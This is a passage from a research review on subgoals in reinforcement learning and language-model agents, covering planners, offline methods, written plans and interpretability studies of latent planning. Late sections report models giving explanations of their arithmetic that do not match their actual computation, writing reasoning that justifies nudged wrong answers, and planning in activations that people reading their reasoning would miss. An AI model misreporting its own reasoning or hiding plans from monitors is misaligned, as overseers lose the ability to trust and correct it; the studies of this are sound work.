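*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler design, which leaves LeWorldModel, the flat planner that H-JEPA builds on, unchanged and adds an upper level that proposes subgoals. In Push-T, the first version did worse than the flat planner at every distance.

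| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| With subgoals | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |

Caselli and colleagues tested whether the lower level could follow subgoals by replacing the proposed ones with states that actually came next in recordings of the task. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, compared with 52.7% for the flat planner. The lower level could follow good subgoals, so the problem was mainly the quality of the proposed ones.

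The upper level proposed poor subgoals because its search exploited mistakes in its world model. It searched for a sequence of large steps that the model predicted would end near the goal, and it could consider steps unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions are unreliable.

When the upper level followed large steps taken from real recordings, its prediction error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the end. When it chose its own steps, the error was only 0.011 at the end but 0.347 at the first subgoal. It had found plans that looked nearly perfect at the end but passed through a bad intermediate state, which the lower level then tried to reach.

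MuZero's policy keeps its search away from actions that its model predicts badly, but this upper level had nothing to play that part.

Caselli and colleagues therefore made the upper level search near large steps from the training recordings. Success rose to 32.7% at 75 steps, almost double the flat planner's rate, and to 48.7% at 50 steps, still below the flat planner's. When the program chose all its subgoals at the start and worked through them in order, success reached 64.0% at 50 steps but only 22.0% at 75, presumably because a fixed list leaves no way to correct an early mistake.

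Another way to get better subgoals is to learn them from successful examples. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) also builds on LeWorldModel, but its upper level does no searching. It is trained on successful demonstrations of Push-T to predict what the scene should look like 25 steps later. The flat planner then plans the actions to reach that scene.

With the goal 75 steps away, the flat planner succeeded in 3.5% of episodes and the version with subgoals in 91.8%. From random starting positions, the flat planner never succeeded, while the version with subgoals succeeded in 82.4% of episodes. Training on only 200 carefully chosen demonstrations gave a success rate of 76.2%.

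These results are preliminary and come from a single task, and the comparison favours the subgoals. The block always has to end up in the same place, so the upper level can learn a routine for that one goal. It also learns from successful demonstrations of the task it will face, while the flat planner works from a picture of the goal. Masip and colleagues did not compare their method with a flat policy that imitates the same demonstrations, which might also have gained a good deal from them.

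### When are subgoals worth having?

AlphaZero avoids all the problems that made these flat agents fail. Self-play gives it a reward to learn from at the start, and it trains its value estimates directly on game results, so errors don't build up along a chain of estimates. It judges a position by its expected result rather than by its resemblance to a picture of checkmate. Such an agent has much less to gain from a separate level that sets subgoals.

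The robot experiments offer some support for this explanation. One of the flat methods that Park and colleagues tested learns which states came later in the recorded journeys, rather than building its values from its own estimates of neighbouring states. It did much better than the other flat methods in the giant maze, but it also failed with eight cubes. Avoiding a chain of estimates may therefore remove one obstacle but leave the policy with a task still too complicated to learn in one piece.

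Whether subgoals help also depends on the distance to the goal. At 25 steps in Push-T, subgoals raised one flat planner's score by five percentage points and lowered another's by about five. When a flat planner is already reliable, an upper level can add little and can still make mistakes. At 75 steps, flat planners did so poorly in all these experiments that even imperfect subgoals could help.

Subgoals still had to be states that the agent could reach. The programs that gained most had some protection against unreachable subgoals. *First return, then explore* describes an agent that returns only to places it has already been. SHARSA proposes subgoals similar to the states that followed in its recordings, and FF-JEPA learns its subgoals from successful demonstrations. Caselli and colleagues' program improved once its search stayed close to recorded behaviour.

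This protection is weakest where subgoals would be most valuable, in tasks that neither the agent nor anyone in its training data has completed. Go-Explore can extend its collection a little at a time, but it needs a simulator or a lot of practice. A planner that has to propose an unfamiliar state must rely on its own predictions about whether it can reach it.

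## Can a flat policy gain what subgoals give?

SHARSA and the world-model planners did better when an upper level gave them intermediate states to reach. But the upper level had to learn which states to propose, and it sometimes proposed bad ones. A flat agent that could get the same benefits another way would avoid both problems.

Subgoals could help for at least four reasons. They may lead an agent to explore more widely, and they may let information about a reward spread back to earlier steps faster. A nearby target also makes it easier to tell a good action from a bad one, and recorded behavior is more likely to include a good example of reaching a nearby place than a distant one. None of these benefits obviously requires the agent to have subgoals when it acts.

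### Borrowing a hierarchy's experience

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compares hierarchical and flat agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze or push blocks. The hierarchical agents did well, while the flat agents made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical agent, HIRO, an upper level picks a new target position every ten steps and a lower level learns to move the robot there.

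One experiment separated learning from exploration by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent took 30% of its training experience from HIRO and the rest from its own attempts. It performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. A flat agent could therefore learn these tasks without an upper level when given good experience.

The shadow agent did best with multi-step rewards, where it learned its values from three steps ahead instead of one. This spreads reward information faster, as HIRO's upper level does by treating ten steps as one. But a flat agent with multi-step rewards and only its own experience still made almost no progress.

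Nachum and colleagues then replaced HIRO's exploration as well. Their first method trains one flat policy to earn reward and another to reach random positions. Every few steps, the program selects which policy acts next, selecting the second a fifth of the time. Their other method trains five flat policies to earn the same reward and switches among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Leaving one policy in control for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step, probably because random single steps tend to cancel out.

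The random positions are not subgoals, because the program picks them without considering whether they help, and the five policies have no intermediate targets. On these tasks, the hierarchy seems to have helped mainly by making the robot do something different for several steps at a time. Nicholas Jong, Todd Hester and Peter Stone had reached a similar conclusion about options in 2008. They found that, apart from exploration, most of the benefit came from letting the program relearn from stored experience, which flat agents can also do.

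These substitutes are only loosely flat, since each needs several policies. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged the policies into one network. They tested only a few hierarchical designs, and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent reuse skills in new tasks.

### Exploring with only the final goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave their agent even less help. It receives one observation of the finished state and no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm has to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. In the fourth, the agent has to get through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task.

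Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, gives each possible future state f a score:

score(s, a, f) = φ(s, a) · ψ(f)

Here φ and ψ are learned lists of numbers, one describing the current state and action and the other describing f. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. Training raises the score of states that came later in the agent's experience and lowers the score of other states. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal. In every practice attempt, the program gives the policy the final goal, even when it is far out of reach.

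The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Liu and colleagues had at first expected the method to work poorly, because the scores for a goal the agent has never reached should be meaningless. In the arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also learned things it didn't need, such as punching the lid to flip it over. It found different solutions in separate training runs. In one, the arm pushed the block against the side of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, and in another it lifted the block and set it down gently.

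The same algorithm succeeded considerably less often on all four tasks when it was trained with a set of goals that people had chosen, ranging from easy to hard. RIS, a method that generates subgoals halfway to the goal, rarely succeeded except in the maze. The RIS result is weaker evidence about subgoals, because RIS also uses a different learning algorithm.

The title overstates the result a little. The agent practises with one goal, but the program also treats many other states as goals when it updates the policy. Performance fell when Liu and colleagues used only the final goal in these updates.

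They admit that they don't have a clear theory of why the method works. They found that the two lists matter, because the method failed with an ordinary network that takes the state, action and goal together and outputs a score directly.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) offers an explanation. The policy heads for states whose ψ is similar to the goal's, and early in training ψ is nearly the same for every state. When the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their ψ less like the goal's, so the policy begins to favour states it has not visited. Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes ψ for the states along its route more like the goal's, and the policy follows that route again.

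Bastankhah and colleagues proved parts of this account under simplifying assumptions. They also found the same two phases in a version that stores ψ in a table, without a neural network. When they stored a single similarity for each pair of states instead of a list for each state, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

They then changed the representations directly. In a simulated building with four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same ψ as the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and often detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite ψ, the agent avoided it and took another route.

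They describe this process as a curriculum of subgoals, but the states that attract the agent don't fit the definition of a subgoal. The agent goes to them because they resemble the goal, whether or not they help it get there, as its detours through the patch show. The process is more like an exploration bonus that shrinks with each visit. There is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the order in which the skills appeared. An arm cannot pick up a block before it can reach it, so reaching the block is a landmark for any agent that has to carry it.

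Bastankhah and colleagues cite later demonstrations of the same kind of exploration in walking robots and in tasks with several agents. But when Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

### Planning between subgoals, acting without them

Multi-step rewards carry reward information back only a few steps at a time. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, use subgoals to carry it much further. For each subgoal g′, their program learns how much reward the agent can expect to collect on the way there from a nearby state, r, and the discounted probability that it will arrive, Γ. It then calculates the value of each subgoal g:

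v(g) = max over g′ of [ r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) v(g′) ]

This is Bellman's rule with jumps between subgoals in place of single steps. With only a few subgoals, the value of reaching the final goal soon spreads across the whole task. The program estimates the values of ordinary states from nearby subgoals and uses these estimates as the potential Φ for a shaped reward. A standard value learner receives this reward and chooses the actions.

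Suppose picking up the key is a subgoal in the corridor and the program has calculated its value correctly. The program's estimates for the cells on the way to the key are then correct too, so the agent immediately loses 0.091 if it steps right from the starting cell, just as it did when the potential was the optimal value function. The agent gets this information on its first attempt, before it has reached cell 6.

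In a grid of four rooms, Lo and colleagues used the doorways and the final goal as subgoals. After one episode of random movement, the simplest ordinary learner had updated the value of only the last action before the goal, but with the subgoals it had updated the values of all the actions it had tried. Subgoals also sped up learning in two tasks where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, even though their placement was somewhat random.

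The shaped reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent never has to pass through a subgoal. LAVI, an earlier method, travels from one landmark to the next and so takes a longer route if the shortest one misses them. (Its landmarks are waypoints chosen in advance, and need not lie on every route.)

However, Lo and colleagues supplied the subgoals and trained the models of r and Γ beforehand, so their results don't account for the work of choosing the subgoals or training the models. Very poorly chosen subgoals made learning worse.

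### Better lessons from nearby goals

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot explore, so better exploration can't explain why subgoals help it. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied the hierarchical method HIQL to find the reason. HIQL learns a single value function that covers every pair of state and goal, and uses it to train both an upper level that picks subgoals and a lower level that reaches them. It learns this function from single steps, so multi-step rewards don't explain its success either.

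HIQL makes actions easier to compare, because when the target is close, a small error in the values is less likely to make the wrong action look better.

Zhou and Kao tested whether this was enough by training a flat policy that used subgoals only to judge actions. For each recorded state, an upper level proposed a subgoal, and the program calculated how much the recorded action helped reach it. The flat policy learned to imitate the actions that helped most. With a four-legged robot in a large maze, an ordinary flat method succeeded in 16% of attempts, theirs in 55%, and HIQL in 90%.

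They attribute the remaining gap mainly to the training examples. Suppose a recorded robot turns left into a side corridor while the exit is on the right. The turn shows how to reach the side corridor, but it is a bad example of how to reach the exit. HIQL trains its lower level with places the robot reached a few steps later as goals, so many of its examples are good. The 55% method paired the same actions with proposed subgoals, which the robot might not have been heading for.

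Their own method, SAW, gives a single flat policy both advantages. The program first learns a value function V(s, g) from the recordings. It then trains a helper policy to reach nearby states, using later states from the same recording as targets. Finally, it trains the flat policy to reach distant goals with the helper's guidance. For a recorded state s and a distant goal g, it takes the state w that came k steps after s in the recording and calculates how much progress w represents:

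A(s, w, g) = V(w, g) − V(s, g)

The more progress w represents, the more strongly the program pushes the flat policy to act as the helper would if it were heading for w. The full training objective, which the program maximises, is:

e^(αA(s, a, g)) log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s, w, g)) D( π(· | s, g) ‖ π_helper(· | s, w) )

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the constants α and β set how strongly the advantages count. The first term is ordinary learning from single actions. For distant goals, single actions have nearly equal advantages, so the second term matters more.

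In the corridor, suppose k is 2 and the recordings include steps in both directions from the start. Picking up the key raises the value from 0.478 to 0.590, and reaching cell 4 without it lowers the value to 0.387. With β = 10, these changes give weights of about 3.1 and 0.4, so the program pushes the flat policy towards the helper's leftward step more than seven times as strongly as towards its rightward step. Afterwards, the program discards the helper, and the flat policy receives only the current state and the final goal.

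Zhou and Kao compared SAW with earlier methods on 20 datasets. The table gives success rates for some of them, including the best of the five other flat methods on each task.

| Task | Best other flat method | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40% | 6% | 40% |
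| Robot arm, three cubes | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze seen in images | 47% | 6% | 10% |

SAW did better than HIQL on 14 of the 20 datasets and was at most three percentage points behind on the other six. Its win on the single-cube dataset depended partly on special tuning, which raised its score from 32% to 72%. SAW also used extra network layers like HIQL's, which helped considerably in the mazes, so comparing it with the other flat methods does not isolate the effect of subgoals.

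The 83% in the large maze came from contrastive reinforcement learning, the same basic algorithm that Liu and colleagues used. It trains directly on states that came later in the recordings and uses no subgoals. The gap between 16% and 90% therefore exaggerates how much an agent needs subgoals in that maze. In the giant maze, the same algorithm reached only 16%, which is better evidence that subgoals help.

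Proposing subgoals while acting also has a drawback for HIQL. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) explains that HIQL's upper level passes the lower level a compressed version of the next state, which the value function has learned, rather than a full description. In the giant mazes, HIQL failed to learn anything useful without this compression, but SAW did worse with it. SAW can use full descriptions because it takes its subgoals from the recordings instead of generating them.

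### Subgoals in training and subgoals in action

These methods use subgoals at different times. HIQL and SHARSA use them when acting, so the agent picks an intermediate state and tries to reach it. SAW, Goal-Space Planning and Transitive RL use them only in training, to work out what the agent should learn. SAW is good evidence that an agent can do many long tasks without an upper level, but it does not show that the agent could have learned those tasks equally well without subgoals.

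Agents may still benefit from using subgoals when they act in some tasks. Zhou and Kao expect methods that generate subgoals to do better than SAW when the recordings contain only poor routes, because SAW can use only intermediate states from later in the same recording. Their experiments also don't settle whether subgoals help in moving eight cubes, the task where Park and colleagues found an upper level most useful, since no method did well even with three. Researchers are also still improving hierarchical agents. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2026) argues that HIQL's upper level often fails to generate effective subgoals, and replaces both of HIQL's policies with ones that can represent more complicated sets of choices.

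A flat policy might also learn to compute subgoals internally, much as the Sokoban networks compute routes. SAW trains its policy to act as though it were heading for a useful nearby state, without giving it that state as an input. Nobody has yet shown whether the network learns to compute the state itself.

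## Do language-model agents need to write down subgoals?

If SAW's flat policy computes an intermediate state on its way to a distant goal, that state is in activations that are hard to read, whereas agents built on language models often write their subgoals in plain English. An agent asked to fix a bug may first list steps such as reproducing the error, finding the faulty function and running the tests, then work through them. This shows that some very capable agents use subgoals, or at least write them down, but not that they need to.

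A language model is a single network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Programmers make it an agent by connecting it to software that describes the situation in text and carries out the commands the model writes. No part of the network is reserved for setting subgoals, so the design is flat. But once the model has written "first get the key", that sentence becomes part of the input for its later actions, much as an upper level's subgoal is an input to a lower level. The agent is then hierarchical in effect, with one network both setting subgoals and choosing actions.

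The subgoals that such an agent writes and acts on are internally represented but usually not hand-specified. The software around the model can blur this distinction by prompting it for a plan. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen prompts to get plans from a model, including one for the most important milestone to achieve next. With that prompt, the agent has to set a subgoal but chooses which one. By contrast, people gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of tasks.

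Language models also train on many plans and to-do lists written by people. Like the networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on recordings of experts, they may have learned subgoals by imitation.

### How often should an agent plan?

Paglieri and colleagues tested written plans in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player earns rewards for 22 achievements. The model reads a text description of the game and replies with an action, or with a plan followed by an action. Each plan stays in the model's input until a new one replaces it.

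They first tested Llama-3.3-70B without extra training. They then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger one. One version learned from the larger model's plans and actions, and another from the same actions alone. Finally, they improved both versions with reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Average tokens written |
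|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
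| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step took about 70 times as much text as never planning and earned almost the same reward. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that an agent that plans too often keeps changing course. In a second task, where the agent had to navigate a network of points it could only partly see, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, though the agent that never planned also doubled back a lot.

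Planning made the smaller model worse when it had not first learned from examples of plans. With reinforcement learning alone, the version that could plan earned a reward of 0.210, compared with 0.274 for the version that could not. After imitation, planning raised the reward from 0.298 to 0.387. Written subgoals evidently help only an agent that has learned to write reasonable ones and act on them.

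Even this comparison doesn't prove that the subgoals themselves made the difference. The planning agent had more text to learn from during imitation, and it wrote about twice as many tokens, each of which gives the network another round of computation before it acts. However, when people wrote the plans, with instructions such as going east to look for iron, the trained agent collected a diamond, which it never did with its own plans. This took about twenty attempts, but it is good evidence that the content of a plan matters.

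The agent also seemed to need its plans less as it improved. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized it slightly for each planning token, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its weights, in which case written subgoals may be more important for learning a task than for doing it afterwards. Alternatively, a few short plans may have been enough from the start.

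Other tasks may call for different amounts of planning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a study in which agents used software tools to complete well-defined data tasks. Agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before each action, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

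An agent might write a sensible plan and then ignore it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested for this in household tasks (ALFWorld), web browsing (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). They had a model write a plan, then gave it to an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. A program counted the plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the program could check in the right order, even if it took other actions in between.

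| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The plans were short, with averages between about five and eight steps, yet in most of these tests the agents followed fewer than half of them. They followed longer plans less often. On WebArena, Qwen followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps but only 18% of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable under such a strict standard. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans.

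Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake, either. If the agent in the corridor plans to fetch the key and then finds the door open, it should skip that step, but the program would count this as a failure to follow the plan.

Oota and colleagues then tried forcing agents to keep to the structure of their plans. The model chose one of four ways of working, and separate software carried out the choice. The options were to follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after each step, divide the task into subgoals for separate workers, or try several plans and keep the most promising result. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

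This suggests that many of the agents' departures from their plans were harmful. But it doesn't isolate the value of subgoals, because the software changed more than whether the agent followed its plan. In ALFWorld, the best method was trying several plans, so some of the gain may come from making several attempts. Dividing the task into subgoals worked best in software repair, where the overall gain was much smaller. The models were also poor at choosing a method. For every model and set of tasks, using the best single method throughout would have beaten the model's own choices.

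All three models are fairly small or built for speed, so the strongest models of 2026 may keep to their plans more reliably.

### Instructions for a robot, parts of a proof

One network can also pass written subgoals to another. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) uses such subgoals in a simulated three-dimensional world that resembles the corridor. An apple lies behind a gate, which the agent can open only by putting an object of the right colour on a sensor. The harder tasks have several objects, and the agent has to find out which colour it needs before choosing one.

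They recorded pairs of people doing such tasks, with one person giving instructions in a chat window and the other controlling the character. A lower-level network learned to follow the instructions, while an upper-level network learned to give them, partly by imitating the human instructors and partly from rewards for reaching the apple. The upper-level network could issue a new instruction every eight steps.

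The flat agent had access to the same data and learned to predict the instructions, but it chose every movement directly. It learned only the two easier tasks, while the hierarchical agent learned all four. The upper level needed both imitation and rewards, since it learned none of the tasks from either alone. In the harder tasks it often gave instructions such as "Drop it", which Ahuja and colleagues think may have corrected the lower level's mistakes.

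This is evidence that subgoals in words can do more than improve a network's training, because predicting the instructions did not help the flat agent as much. Still, the study covered only four tasks, and the hierarchical agent's lower level could already follow simple commands. SAW later showed that a flat policy can do much better when it learns from subgoals in a different way.

Some large robot policies, such as π₀.₅ and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, can generate a subtask in words before choosing the movements to carry it out. A policy described as end-to-end can therefore still use explicit subgoals.

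A robot may be unable to carry out a sensible instruction. SayCan, an early system described in *The Horizon Gap*, therefore weighed each step proposed by a language model against a learned estimate of whether the robot could do it. Formal languages for mathematics allow a much better check. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) presents a language model that uses reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals, as AlphaProof does in its search. A computer can verify the proof of each part, so the model doesn't have to judge for itself whether it has reached a subgoal. A game-playing agent has no such guarantee. One of Paglieri and colleagues' agents correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but then tried to make the tool without checking that it had access to a furnace.

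### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

An agent may have a plan without writing it down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents good evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the model planned a rhyme in advance or looked for one only at the end of the second line, the researchers trained another network to reproduce much of the model's computation with features. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

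Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". When the "rabbit" or "green" feature was inserted in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem's second line originally described a peaceful night, but with "green" inserted it ended with a meadow. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only when done at the line break.

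The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. The model therefore chose a word and then wrote a line leading to it, whereas the Sokoban networks marked every square on a route in the same way. "Rabbit" is a reasonable candidate for a subgoal, because the line had to rhyme and could have ended with "habit" instead. But the word also completes the couplet, so it is a less clear example than fetching a key to open a door.

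Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some of its plans. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Do larger models plan further ahead?

Later studies of openly available models agree that planning tends to get stronger with size but disagree about the size at which it starts. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a demanding standard for planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause it both to write that word and to prepare the preceding text for it. For example, if a model represents "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas", writing "is" next does not count as planning, since it could have written "is" without knowing the answer.

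One study tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", because the next word would be "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. It did so less often when its features for the planned word were suppressed, and smaller models did so more often when the corresponding features were strengthened. In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

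In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by altering the model's features at the end of the first line. The second line changed too, but its wording did not seem to lead up to the new rhyme. When they removed the last word from both versions of the second line, the model was about as likely to supply the new rhyme after the original as after the altered one. But they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during this test, which may have hidden a small difference between the lines.

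Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a different test and reached a more positive conclusion. They gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to finish them. In all the models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, so the line itself had led towards the rhyme. When they steered a model to another rhyme, the new line usually led towards that rhyme about as strongly. The 23 models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the effects were generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

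Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have chosen its rhyming word in advance, but a model need not do this. It can look back at the last word of the first line when it needs the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), probes found more information about the rhyme at the line break in larger models, across three model families. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The effect was close to zero in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models did switch when Ma and Rui instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line.

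A model can represent that a line must rhyme with "fright" without having chosen "night" as its target. So Maar and colleagues' results are better evidence that small models write towards a rhyme than that they choose a specific target word.

All these plans concern one word or one line of text. They show that a language model can plan without writing the plan down, but not that it could do the same for the many steps of repairing software.

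### Does the written plan cause the action?

If a model can plan silently, its written plan may leave out what determines its actions. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer, separately working out that it ends in 5, and combining the two. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

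That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have caused the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can be misleading too. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Researchers have since found the same problem in newer models trained to reason at length. In such cases, the answer probably influenced the reasoning more than the reverse.

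Plans for action are easier to test, because researchers can change the plan and watch what the agent does. For example, written subgoals affected the Crafter agent's behaviour when it collected a diamond by following people's plans. Its own plans matched its behaviour less closely. According to another language model that judged the games, the agent completed 20% of its plans within fifteen steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. It neither finished the remaining 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

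A more direct experiment would be to replace an agent's written subgoal, such as "get the key", with a different one. If the agent still went for the key, the written subgoal did not cause it to do so. If it changed course, the written subgoal had some influence, although the agent could still have other aims that it never wrote down. Hanna and Ameisen raise plans that exist only in a model's activations as a safety concern, because people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would miss them. They found little such complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size.

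## Does the bitter lesson apply to hand-designed subgoals?

Designers have to decide how much of the search for subgoals to leave to the agent, whether it writes them down or keeps them in its activations. The designers of Dreamer 4 wrote the list of subgoals themselves, while Paglieri and colleagues let their agents write their own. People who think hand-written lists are bound to be outperformed eventually often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay by Richard Sutton, who had helped invent options twenty years earlier.

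### What Sutton argued

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can improve their programs only by adding knowledge. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

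Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with values learned from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision programs used to look for edges and other features that people had chosen, but now use neural networks that learn their own features.

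According to Sutton, human knowledge helped at first each time, but the gains then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning. He concludes that researchers should build "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

A hand-specified subgoal builds a human discovery into an agent's training. For example, people worked out that a Minecraft player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and they put that knowledge into DreamerV3's reward. If the bitter lesson holds, such rewards will help for a while, but agents without them will eventually do better.

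The bitter lesson doesn't imply that agents should have no subgoals. Sutton never mentions subgoals in the essay, and an agent can work out its own without any of its designers' discoveries. A general procedure for finding subgoals is a method of discovery, just as tree search is.

The bitter lesson could still be read as an argument against subgoals altogether. Sutton warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and people tend to describe their own plans as a series of subgoals. On this reading, a separate level for subgoals is one more human idea that a large enough flat network could do without. The essay allows for this, but Sutton's later work supports subgoals.

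### Making a subgoal out of a feature

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way for an agent to set itself subgoals. The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w_d x_d(s)

Each feature x is a number that describes the state. For example, one feature might be 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. Its weight w is the agent's current estimate of how much having the key adds to future reward.

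For a chosen feature i, the agent practises a subtask. It collects as much of the ordinary reward as it can and then stops, at which point it receives a stopping value:

z(s) = v(s) + (Wᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

Here Wᵢ is one of the highest values the feature's weight has had. Suppose the door in the corridor is sometimes locked and sometimes open. The weight of having the key was 0.25 when the door was locked, and it has fallen to 0.05 now that the door is open. The agent then gets a bonus of 0.20 for stopping in a state where it has the key. It learns to fetch the key while the key is of little use, and can plan with that skill as a single step once the door is locked again. Sutton and colleagues point out that if the weight never changed, the agent could learn its value once and would have nothing to plan.

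The subtask is called "reward-respecting" because it counts the ordinary reward along the way. In a test grid of two rooms joined by a hallway, the most direct route to the hallway crossed an area where the agent lost one point per step. With a shortest-path skill, the agent went through this area, while with the reward-respecting skill it went around. The reward-respecting skill made planning much faster, but the shortest-path skill made it slower than planning with single actions alone, even though both skills led to the hallway, which every route to the goal passes through. A landmark can therefore make a bad subgoal if the agent ignores the penalties along the way.

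In a larger grid with four rooms, reward-respecting skills again gave the fastest planning but didn't lead to a better final plan. Planning with single actions eventually finished slightly ahead, though Sutton and colleagues doubt that this small difference means much. The researchers also chose the hallways as features themselves. Their method turns features into subgoals but doesn't find the features, and they describe this use of features as arguably the least proven of their ideas.

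Sutton's OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge") is meant to fill that gap. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps that the agent repeats without a designer telling it which features are worth attaining. The agent constructs a new feature, sets itself the subtask of attaining it, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model.

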